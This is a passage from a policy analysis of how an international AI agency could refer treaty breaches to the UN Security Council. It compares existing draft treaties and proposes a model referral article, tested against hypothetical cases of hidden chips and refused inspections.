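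Enforcement is weak. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls, so governments largely decide for themselves what is enough. States report to a committee of all fifteen Council members, which works by consensus and has a small group of experts. The committee can ask questions and match states with donors, but it cannot carry out inspections or impose penalties. Most states have submitted at least one report, but the reports contain much less information about whether officials apply the laws than about what the laws are.

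### The two foundations compared

| | Council-created body | Treaty-based agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | All UN members at once | Only the states that join |
| Speed of creation | UNSCOM began inspecting two months after the vote, but Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years | The OPCW began work about five years after negotiators finished its treaty; the test ban treaty is still not in force |
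| Access rights | Whatever the Council orders; in Iraq, any site without notice | Whatever the members accept, usually with protection for secrets |
| Independence | The Council sets the mandate and may choose the head; UNSCOM also relied on borrowed staff | Members elect the governing body, and none has a veto |
| Funding | Improvised: frozen assets, donations and oil revenue for UNSCOM | Regular dues from members |
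| Durability | One veto can block renewal if the mandate has an end date | Continues unless its members dissolve it, though any of them may leave |
| Coverage of permanent members | Legally possible, but no Council-created weapons inspectorate has covered one | The OPCW has verified the destruction of Russian and American chemical weapons |

If a verification body's mandate has an end date, a permanent member can close the body by vetoing its renewal. This is how Russia closed the Syrian investigation, and how Russia and China ended the expert panel on Iran in 2026. UNMOVIC had no end date, so closing it required a new decision. The Council did not make that decision until June 2007, more than four years after the last inspection, and the office shut the following February, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). A body without an end date may outlive its usefulness,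 but no single member can close it for reporting something unwelcome.

### What the Council could do about AI

No government appears to have asked the Council to create an AI inspectorate. In the Council's September 2025 debate, Slovenia made the much more modest suggestion of regular briefings on how AI affects peace and security, according to the Stimson Center (2025). Russia objected that Council work on AI would duplicate efforts elsewhere. The four-member statement of that December, which Slovenia initiated, took no position on how to govern AI, the Stimson Center notes.

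A Council resolution is best suited to setting up a temporary inquiry into a single incident. Suppose an AI system operating from one country disabled hospitals in several others. The Council could send investigators within weeks and give them the right to examine logs and question staff, even if the first country had joined no AI treaty. Their mandate should run until they deliver their report, to avoid renewal votes like those that ended the Syrian investigation.

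Finding the investigators would be harder. UNSCOM borrowed experts because few countries had them. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for American and Chinese companies, and they might see things in a competitor's data centre that their employers would like to copy. UNMOVIC dealt with a similar problem by training inspectors in advance. By March 2006 it had trained 381 people, most of them on a list to be called when needed. The UN could keep a similar list for AI at little cost, drawing people from many countries and hiring them as UN staff for each inquiry. A permanent member could still veto an inquiry into an incident on its own territory.

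The Council would also be well suited to requiring all states to control advanced chips, because smugglers can move to any country that stays outside a treaty. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require each government to license exports, record who owns large numbers of chips and punish illegal sales. China might see this as American export policy under another name. A resolution that applied only to groups acting without a government's permission would be easier to accept, but it would not cover a forbidden project that a government ran or licensed.

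To avoid the weakness of Resolution 1540, the Council would need inspectors to check the reports. It had inspectors in Iraq. From 1996, suppliers had to give notice of sensitive civilian goods sent there, and inspectors confirmed that the goods had reached the declared user. UNMOVIC judged the system very successful. Checking chips worldwide would be a far larger job, probably one for a permanent agency.

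Regular inspection of the largest American and Chinese data centres needs a treaty. Inspectors would have to return for years, with steady funding and agreed protection for company secrets, and both governments would have to keep letting them in.

The strongest argument for using a resolution even here is that an American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty but can instruct the US ambassador to vote for a resolution the same day. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, the Council could bind every UN member to them within hours. But an open-ended resolution would be harder to leave than most treaties. A state can withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, but if either power wanted to end the resolution, the other could veto its repeal. If the resolution had an end date, either could stop the inspections by vetoing renewal. The two governments might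 accept that arrangement for a year or two while they negotiated a treaty.

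## What proposals for an international AI agency say about the Council

Proposals for an international AI agency contain little treaty language that a government could copy if it wanted the Security Council to enforce limits on AI. In two of the most detailed draft treaties, the articles on disputes and enforcement do not require anyone to report a breach to the Security Council. These drafts rely on their own council and, if it fails, on governments acting alone. Other proposals would use trade restrictions or leave enforcement to each government.

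Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and deployment of the most advanced AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, an agency could establish that a breach had occurred, but who would act on it remains an open question. Governments would also first have to agree on what counts as a breach. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and find suggested training limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference, so a training run could breach one proposed treaty while staying well within the limit of another.

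### Referral on the IAEA's model

Guterres has compared a future AI agency to the IAEA since June 2023, when he said that he would favour such a body but that only member states could create it. He praised the IAEA's technical knowledge and what he called its limited regulatory functions. That July, at the Council's first debate on AI, he named two other possible models, the UN's civil aviation agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power over states. Comparing the agency to the IAEA therefore did not commit him to a referral clause.

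His advisory body on AI was more cautious. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which now exist. It left a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, for a time when the risks might be more serious. The Elders, a group of former leaders, welcomed its advice that the UN should play a "connecting role" among the many bodies working on AI. If the UN did only that, it would have no findings of its own to refer to the Council.

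A commentary published by the National University of Singapore calls for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It argues that companies' voluntary commitments cannot substitute for public authority.

The best reason to give an international AI agency a referral clause is that the Security Council can authorise force and bind states that never joined the treaty. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes, and neither has shown much interest in opening its own laboratories to inspection. The United States rejects centralised control of AI. China favours a larger role for the UN and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but it presented this as a forum for cooperation and for spreading access to AI, which would have little to report to the Council without inspectors.

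### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The Executive Council would appoint the head of a technical body and set that body's budget. It could act only by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

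A government that suspected another would notify it, the technical body's Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An accuser not satisfied with the explanation could ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council called for an inspection, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both sides would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

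If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include military strikes. The articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the Executive Council's own decisions.

In their commentary on these articles, Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention sends cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and add that recommendations from the Executive Council they propose "may be similarly escalated". Their article on disputes does not include this step, so nobody would have a duty to take it.

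They defend the small membership by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and lets the parties change the rules quickly. A small membership would also work well against a third country. If Washington and Beijing both suspected a hidden data centre in another member state, they could order an inspection the same day, and Britain, France and Russia could not veto it.

The proposed arrangement would work badly against the United States or China, because the articles on decisions and disputes do not require an accused member to step aside. Either country could block an inspection of one of its own sites, a finding against itself and any penalty. On the IAEA's Board, a permanent member of the Security Council cannot block a finding against itself.

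Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations before it begins. China could not force a finding against an American laboratory, but it could refuse to let the laboratory's declared run begin. A deadlock would therefore stop the training, instead of blocking a penalty as it does in the Security Council. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, so each could judge the other without a formal finding. Neither rule would help much against an undeclared site.

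The draft's notes on withdrawal describe stronger measures that the draft leaves out. Each power could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chip clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licences. No council would then have to vote on a penalty. But a government could use such a switch in an unrelated dispute, and neither power is likely to want its economy to depend on chips that its rival can turn off.

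### Fifteen seats and no veto

Another draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its articles on disputes and force are nearly identical to those of Scher and colleagues, but its council is very different. Like the Security Council, the Executive Council of its International Superintelligence Agency would have 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten countries elected by region for two years, but none would have a veto.

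Most decisions, including approving a challenge inspection, would need only a majority. With all 15 members present, eight could find that the United States or China had broken the treaty. Baruch wanted a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, and it would fix the main defect of the two-member council.

Majority rule would also make it much harder to persuade the United States and China to join the treaty, because eight other governments could order them to surrender hardware. If either country stayed out, much of the most advanced AI would be unregulated. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states, including the Security Council's permanent members, to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests. They are probably right, and this is a strong reason to reject majority rule.

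*If Anyone Builds It* also reverses the two-member draft's rule on permission, under which a run would stay on hold if the agency did not respond. A planned run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would instead be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days of the report, although the agency could extend the deadline any number of times. An overworked agency could therefore let a dangerous run through by accident.

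If the agency determined that a declared training run violated the treaty, the draft would require it to give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. The parties would receive this information even if the Executive Council failed to reach a majority. The Security Council is not among the recipients, but any party that belonged to the UN could take the information there under Article 35 of the UN Charter. However, the duty to report covers only declared runs, and a violator would be unlikely to declare its most serious violation.

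### Protective action when a council is blocked

Both drafts provide for the possibility that every council fails. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, may take necessary and proportionate action to stop it. The party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The target could be another party, a state that never joined or one that had withdrawn.

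Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, governments must try other measures before reaching this point. The article gives four examples: trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government could choose from these and would not have to wait for the Council to answer. A veto would not remove its right to act under the treaty. Since 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in about three days, a government could call almost any suspected run an emergency and skip the appeal.

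Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments will defend themselves regardless of what a treaty provides. In their view, an explicit threat deters violators better than a vague one and lets the parties agree on limits. The acting government would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the threat as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards. In the two-member version, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. A majority of the 15 members could overrule it.

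The legal basis for strikes is weak. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, but a training run is far removed from an attack. A party to the treaty could arguably consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, but a state that never joined has not consented, and the parties cannot waive its rights under the Charter. The Security Council could lawfully authorise such a strike, which is a good reason to keep the Council in the design. Article 51 also requires a government to report any act of self-defence to the Council immediately, whereas the drafts require only a public statement.

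Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, but both countries kept inspectors out afterwards. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would risk a nuclear war, so the threat of bombing may not be believable against the two countries that matter most.

### Coalitions that restrict trade

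Robert Trager and others proposed a milder form of pressure in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, an International AI Organisation would certify countries that meet common safety standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The organisation would identify breaches, and its members' customs officers would enforce the trade restrictions without a Security Council vote. A member that kept trading freely with a violator would no longer qualify for its own certificate, which gives members a reason to enforce the restrictions.

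Some evidence supports this approach. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. The European Union already keeps AI systems that break its rules out of its market.

A coalition could also include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing their agreement, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

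*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, among other options. The paper assumes that computing power will keep driving progress, so advanced AI will continue to depend on huge, expensive and visible facilities. If developers learned to do without large clusters, a coalition of chip suppliers would lose most of its influence.

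An article in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, calls a comprehensive treaty unrealistic because AI is so hard to define, measure and monitor. It argues instead for a coalition of major powers that would agree on thresholds and risk categories, coordinate their testing standards and share incident reports. A coalition is a sensible place to start, but if verification is "close to impossible", as the article puts it, a coalition could not police its thresholds any better than a treaty agency could.

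A coalition has the most influence over countries that need its chips or markets. An American-led coalition would be unlikely to punish the United States, and if China were left out, it would have more reason to build its own supply chain. Nobody outside the coalition would have to follow its restrictions.

### Enforcement by each government

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would require a pause only if testing showed that a project was too dangerous. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in several countries, would set a computing threshold and examine any model above it during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. An international institution might carry out the inspections, but each government would be responsible for enforcement. The proposed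 provisions give the Security Council no role and set no penalty for a government that lets the project continue.

This plan has the advantage of using existing institutions. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other governments would have to trust its results. A government could also pressure its institute to clear a project that the government was funding. China had no single official institute when the proposal appeared in March 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

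*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes that countries accept general commitments first and negotiate specific protocols later, as under the UN climate convention. One protocol could sort AI into four levels of risk. The lowest would need no international rules, and the next would need licences. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed.

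The institutions under that protocol could include a council for the main political decisions, an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism to settle disputes. The main attraction of a framework convention is that governments could join before resolving their hardest disagreements. The danger is that enforcement would be the issue they put off longest. A dispute mechanism could rule that a country had broken the rules but might not be able to make it comply. Nicaragua won a judgment against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1986 and could not make it comply.

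Appeals for binding limits have had little effect so far. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for international "red lines" on AI and asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said the appeal was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement.

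On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Companies could start without waiting for a treaty. But the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and the objection from NUS to voluntary commitments would apply in full.

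### The Security Council or a council of AI powers

Replacing the Security Council with a council of the United States and China would remove the British, French and Russian vetoes but keep the two that matter most. Neither body could do much in a case against the United States or China. The other power's likely reaction, and its right to refuse permission for declared training runs, would probably restrain a violator more than any vote.

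The choice matters more when the suspect is a third country. A council of AI powers could order an inspection and reach a finding within days, but it could only call for sanctions, whereas the Security Council could make them binding. An AI treaty would do best to use both, by having the AI powers' council make the finding and requiring it to send that finding to the Security Council. If Russia then vetoed sanctions, the United States and China could still stop selling chips to the violator. They would lack the Security Council's legal authority but keep most of the practical pressure.

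The table sets the main proposals beside an agency that copied the IAEA's referral clause.

| Proposal | Who finds a breach | Who decides the response | Security Council's role | If the vote is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with the IAEA's clause | Governing body, by majority | Security Council | Can order sanctions or authorise force | The finding stands, and states respond on their own |
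| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by consensus | The same two | Possible escalation; one of several options before force | Any party may take protective action |
| If Anyone Builds It | Council of 15, by majority | The same council | Its permanent members get seats; one of several options before force | Any party may take protective action |
| Trager and others | Certifying organisation | Certified countries, through trade limits | None needed | Countries can still restrict trade |
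| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Each government | None | No penalty |

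## Drafting a referral clause for an AI agency

Former officials have given detailed advice on repairing the IAEA's referral clause, and their disagreements apply to AI too. Their advice is summarized below. The drafting choices, model clause and invented cases after it are original analysis, and no government has proposed them.

### Advice from the nuclear regime

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council pass one binding resolution setting out in advance what would follow any future finding of noncompliance (*The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, 2006). A finding would automatically give inspectors wider access and suspend the state's most sensitive nuclear work for ten years. The state would also have sixty days to accept safeguards that continued even if it left the NPT.

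Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with Non-Compliance* (2008) contains a full draft of a Security Council resolution. The Council would order wider access, and the Director General would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating. If the state was not cooperating, the Council would order it to suspend sensitive work, and after another 60 days would tell all governments to stop military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt argues that with such a resolution in place, the Board would probably have reported Iran in November 2003, because Iran could no longer have offered cooperation and a suspension in exchange for delay.

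The draft provides that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a new resolution at each stage, but this would not be automatic. No resolution can compel members to vote for another, so a permanent member could veto any of the three. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, accepts the veto for sanctions. In that version, the Council would have to meet if the Director General could not report compliance within 60 days, but its members would keep their vetoes and choose the penalty. For withdrawal from the NPT, he suggests that permanent members declare that they do not intend to cast a veto alone. Russia and China vetoed together over Syria in 2017 and Iran in 2026, so a similar promise would not have restrained either country.

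Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, proposed a much harsher timetable. A violator would have two weeks to reverse course. The Council would then cut off its trade in week 3, its commercial flights in week 5 and its sea and air routes in week 7, and take military action in week 9.

Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, sympathises with both men but doubts that their plans would work. Ford, who had attended IAEA Board meetings for the United States, objects that automatic penalties would hand the Council's decision to a Board he considered badly politicised. He sees no reason for Russia or China to agree. Russia and China did accept snapback in 2015, but only for Iran. Ford thinks extra inspection rights are the most the Council might accept.

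Ford's other objection matters more for AI. Ramberg's penalties would apply only if the state failed to correct its violation, so a government caught with a secret plant could open it to inspectors and keep it. Likewise, a government that admitted inspectors after a forbidden training run would still have the model. An AI treaty should therefore not close a case just because the government has admitted inspectors.

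Other reformers have tried to define noncompliance. In 2004 Australia suggested limiting the term to breaches with possible implications for international peace. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, replies that judging those implications is the Council's job. Small amounts of undeclared material were an early sign of a weapons programme in North Korea, but not in South Korea. He also expects accused governments to contest words such as "significant" and "inadequate" in any list of criteria, and concludes that the process cannot be "machine-like and automatic".

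Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, proposes that any special report by the Director General on one country should count as a report of noncompliance unless it states otherwise. Critics might fear that officials would then bury serious breaches in the annual report. Goldschmidt answers that officials would not risk the agency's credibility, and that the Board can soften a referral by making it "for information purposes only", as it did for Libya.

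The record gives the critics some support. The IAEA's staff had already learned to avoid the word "non-compliance", and Findlay points out that a Director General has an incentive to keep a case away from the Council, which tends to ask for more work without providing more money. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) reports that the Board also left "non-compliance" out of a February 1993 resolution on North Korea to avoid escalating the dispute. Officials can avoid a duty to report if it applies only once they use a particular word.

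A refusal of access is harder to disguise if the treaty defines what counts as one. When Syria refused an inspection of a declared research reactor in 2010, the IAEA's head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, thought it had handed the agency a "golden ticket". But the agency's legal adviser told governments that talks on a new date were under way, and did not call the refusal a violation. The adviser would have had little room for interpretation if the treaty had set a deadline, in hours, for granting access.

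Delay also gives a violator time to remove evidence. Inspectors asked to visit an Iranian workshop in February 2003, got full access in May and could take samples only in August, after Iran had substantially altered the premises (Goldschmidt 2008). Two decades later, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) was still criticising the Board for not setting Iran a deadline followed by immediate referral.

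### The drafting choices

| Trigger | Precedent | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven breach | IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | A finding that is hard to dismiss | Time, and cases in which nobody can prove what the chips computed |
| Inability to verify | IAEA model safeguards agreement, paragraph 19 | Action without proof of guilt | Protection for a state whose records are merely poor |
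| Denied access | Resolution 1441, paragraph 11 | A test that takes hours and little judgement | Violators who open the site after emptying it |
| Imminent danger | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII, paragraph 36 (gravity and urgency) | A chance to act before any harm | Certainty, since it rests on a prediction |

A treaty can use all four triggers, but it should treat them differently. The secretariat can refer a denial of access on its own because the facts are simple. The other three triggers require judgement, so governments will want a say in those referrals.

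If the secretariat decides alone, it can act within hours, but one official's mistake or politics may decide the outcome. A governing body, as in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, gives a referral more authority, but can also delay it more easily. The drafters could also borrow the rule for challenge inspections in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that a case goes forward unless enough members object. Governments could then let a referral happen without publicly voting against a powerful state, but a weak case may also go forward because nobody wanted the trouble of stopping it.

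Where members vote, the IAEA's rule of a simple majority of votes cast makes referral easiest. Requiring two-thirds of all members, as in Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, protects the accused state better but makes referral much harder. A low threshold is reasonable for referral because it mostly sends information to the Security Council, but penalties should require a higher one. Article IX of the same treaty bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop an inspection, and an AI treaty should extend that rule to referral. Excluding the accused would probably be the hardest term for the United States and China to accept.

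Article V of the test ban treaty uses "may", which leaves room for diplomacy but also for inaction. "Shall" removes that choice only if the treaty also sets a deadline. Without one, the IAEA's Board took 454 days to make a report that it called "required". If the deadline is short, inspectors will sometimes send the Council an unfinished analysis, so the report should state how confident the agency is, and the agency should update it.

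A detailed report persuades more governments but also exposes more secrets. The inspected state could propose deletions, as under the test ban treaty, but the agency should decide which to accept. Naming the chip suppliers would add pressure but might make them less willing to help inspectors.

Like the IAEA, an AI agency should report noncompliance to the General Assembly and its own members as well as to the Security Council, because the Assembly can debate a case after a veto in the Council and the members control the supply of chips. However, sharing reports more widely makes leaks more likely and a mistaken accusation harder to withdraw.

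Interim orders, such as the 30-day limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can take effect at a data centre before the Council meets. They can also stop lawful work for a month because of a false alarm. An agency without such powers avoids that harm but cannot stop a training run from finishing before the Council meets.

Finally, the treaty needs a fallback in case the Council does not act. A clause letting members respond as they choose would be easy to agree on, but members could easily ignore it. Automatic trade limits after a fixed period, modelled on the 30 days in Resolution 2231, would be more credible but could start a trade war over a disputed finding.

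### A model article

The model uses short deadlines, an easy referral and a harder test for penalties. Paragraph 3 offers two versions of the decision.

1. If a party does not give inspectors the access this treaty requires within 24 hours of a written request, the Director General shall refer the case 72 hours after that deadline. The Director General shall not do so if the party has by then given access or agreed with the Director General on an adequate substitute.

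2. The Director General shall report to the governing body, within 24 hours of receiving it, credible evidence that a party has breached this treaty, that the agency cannot verify its compliance, or that its AI activities pose an imminent danger to other states. The party may reply within 48 hours.

3. [Version A: Within seven days of that report, the governing body shall decide by a majority of members present and voting whether the evidence supports any of these grounds. If it does, the Director General shall refer the case.] [Version B: The Director General shall refer the case seven days after that report unless two-thirds of members present and voting object.] The accused party and any state that has formally accused it may speak but not vote on any decision under this article.

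4. The Director General shall send each referral to all parties and, through the UN Secretary-General, to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It shall state the facts, the evidence, the agency's confidence, the party's reply and the known suppliers of the chips. It shall omit model weights, source code and details that would help an intruder. The party may propose deletions, and the Director General shall decide on them.

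5. From the expiry of the 24 hours in paragraph 1, or from a report under paragraph 2, the Director General may order the party to stop a named training run, switch off named chips and preserve records. An order lapses after 30 days unless the governing body renews it.

6. If the Council has not decided on measures within 30 days of a referral, or as soon as a veto defeats a draft requiring the party to comply, all other parties shall stop supplying it with advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. This applies only while the party denies access, or if the governing body has found a breach by two-thirds of members voting, including at least half of all members. It does not apply if nine Council members have voted for a draft rejecting the referral. Nothing in this paragraph authorises force.

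7. Measures under paragraphs 5 and 6 end 14 days after the Director General reports that the party has complied and has accounted for its conduct, unless a majority of the governing body objects. The Director General shall correct any error in a referral within 24 hours of discovering it and inform every recipient.

8. A contested referral is a dispute between the accused party and the other parties for the purposes of Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. Withdrawal from this treaty does not end an open case. Nothing in this article limits a state's right to approach the Council itself.

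Under paragraph 6, the vote count in the Council triggers duties that the treaty's members owe each other. The paragraph does not change the Charter's voting rules, and a binding Council decision would still override those duties.

Paragraph 7 fills a gap that Findlay identifies in the IAEA's system, which has no set procedure for declaring that a state has returned to compliance. The United States worried that the Director General would unilaterally clear Iran, so in 2008 it arranged a Board resolution on Libya to establish that the decision belonged to the Board.

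The agreement with the UN would need a companion paragraph:

> The Secretary-General shall pass any referral to the Presidents of the Security Council and the General Assembly within 24 hours and submit it for the Council's provisional agenda. The United Nations shall inform the Agency within 30 days of any action the Council has taken. Recipients of confidential material shall observe the Agency's restrictions on it. The Agency need not supply model weights.

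### A middle power hides 10,000 chips

Suppose a party without a veto buys 10,000 H100 chips and declares none of them. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $310 million, which many governments could afford. On day 0 the party starts a training run of 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The run will pass the limit on day 3 and take 29 days in total.

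Scher and colleagues suggest finding hidden chips by combining supply records, power monitoring, intelligence and whistleblowers. In this scenario, a supplier's sales do not match the government's declarations, and an electrician identifies a building suspected of holding the chips. The secretariat asks for access on day 6. The government can refuse, or it can quickly remove the chips and then let inspectors in.

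| Day | The government refuses | The government opens an empty hall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The deadline passes and the Director General orders the chips switched off | Inspectors find power and cooling for 10,000 chips, but no chips |
| 8 | The government ignores the order | The Director General reports that the agency cannot verify compliance |
| 10 | The Director General refers the case without a vote | The government replies that it never used the hall |
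| 11 | The Secretary-General passes on the referral | Inspectors trace the missing chips |
| 14 | The Council meets, after the usual three days' notice | The governing body debates the evidence |
| 15 | Members negotiate a draft | Version A: referral needs a majority. Version B: referral goes ahead unless two-thirds object |
| 16 | The Council orders a shutdown, or a veto starts the chip cutoff | The Secretary-General passes on any referral |
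| 29 | The run ends, if nobody has stopped it | The run is behind schedule because of the move |

The clause helps most if the government refuses and the Council is united. The referral then comes four days after the request, whereas the IAEA's wording would set no limit on the delay. But even if the government obeyed the Council on day 16, it would keep a partly trained model that had already used more than five times the permitted computation. If a permanent member protects the government, the training run finishes on time. The cutoff would make it harder to expand the cluster or replace broken chips, but would not affect the chips already running.

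The two versions lead to different outcomes only if the government opens the empty hall. Under Version A, a hesitant majority could end the case on day 15. The case would probably reach the Council under Version B, but the cutoff would still require the governing body to find a breach. If inspectors had found the 10,000 undeclared chips, they would have proved a breach whatever the chips had computed, and either version would probably have worked.

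Neither version would have caught a run of 10^24 operations, which would have ended three days before the secretariat asked for access. The clause also has no effect on undiscovered sites.

### A permanent member refuses inspectors

In the other case, a permanent member has declared a large data centre, but its power use does not match its training records. The secretariat asks for access on day 0. On day 1 the government refuses, citing national security, and the Director General orders it to preserve the records. The referral goes out on day 4 and reaches the Council on day 5.

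On day 8, nine Council members put the case on the agenda over the accused state's objection. The state's critics first propose an investigation under Chapter VI of the UN Charter and argue that paragraph 8 of the model article obliges the state to abstain. No Council member has abstained on that ground since 1960, so it would probably vote no, and the other members would then dispute whether its vote counted. On day 10, the accused state vetoes a second draft resolution, which would have ordered it to admit the inspectors. The General Assembly must then meet by about day 24.

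Under paragraph 6, the chip cutoff also begins on day 10. It could hurt France, Russia or the United Kingdom, which depend more on foreign chips. It would have less effect on China, which is used to such controls, or on the United States, because some suppliers would probably break their promise to stop selling to it.

The choice between Versions A and B makes no difference here, because a refusal of access goes to the Council without a vote. It would matter if the government admitted inspectors but disputed their readings. Small countries might not dare to form a majority against the United States or China under Version A, but under Version B they could let the referral go ahead by doing nothing.

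The clause gives the rival power a dated, neutral account within four days, which may stop it from acting on a rumour, but the clause cannot get inspectors into the building. The account may equally convince the rival to resume its own forbidden work, and no wording in a referral clause would prevent that.

### Abuse of the clause

A government could use forged evidence to get inspectors sent to a rival's most sensitive laboratory. The rival would have to either admit them and risk exposing its secrets, or refuse and face referral four days later. For undeclared sites, the treaty's inspection rules should require evidence from at least two independent sources and let the inspected state shield unrelated equipment. Two sources that seem independent might still have got their evidence from the same forger.

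Version A is more vulnerable to a hostile majority, which could refer a rival on thin evidence. This would mostly damage the rival's reputation, because the cutoff requires a larger vote. But a bloc that controlled the governing body could also meet the test for that vote in paragraph 6, and nothing short of nine votes in the Council could then prevent the cutoff. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2025 by 19 votes to 3, which would have met the test even though almost a third of the Board abstained.

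Version B gives more power to the Director General, who could refer a case even if most members doubted it, as long as the doubters fell short of two-thirds. A Director General who wanted to protect a state could also decide that the evidence was not "credible" and never start the clock. The treaty could reduce both risks by having a standing panel of outside experts review the evidence within the seven days, and by letting a third of the governing body demand a report.

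A permanent member could start the cutoff early by vetoing a draft resolution against the accused and claiming that it was too weak. Drafters who consider this too dangerous could delete the words about a veto from paragraph 6, so that the cutoff starts only after the full 30 days. With that change, the cutoff in the first case would begin on day 40, eleven days after the run had ended.
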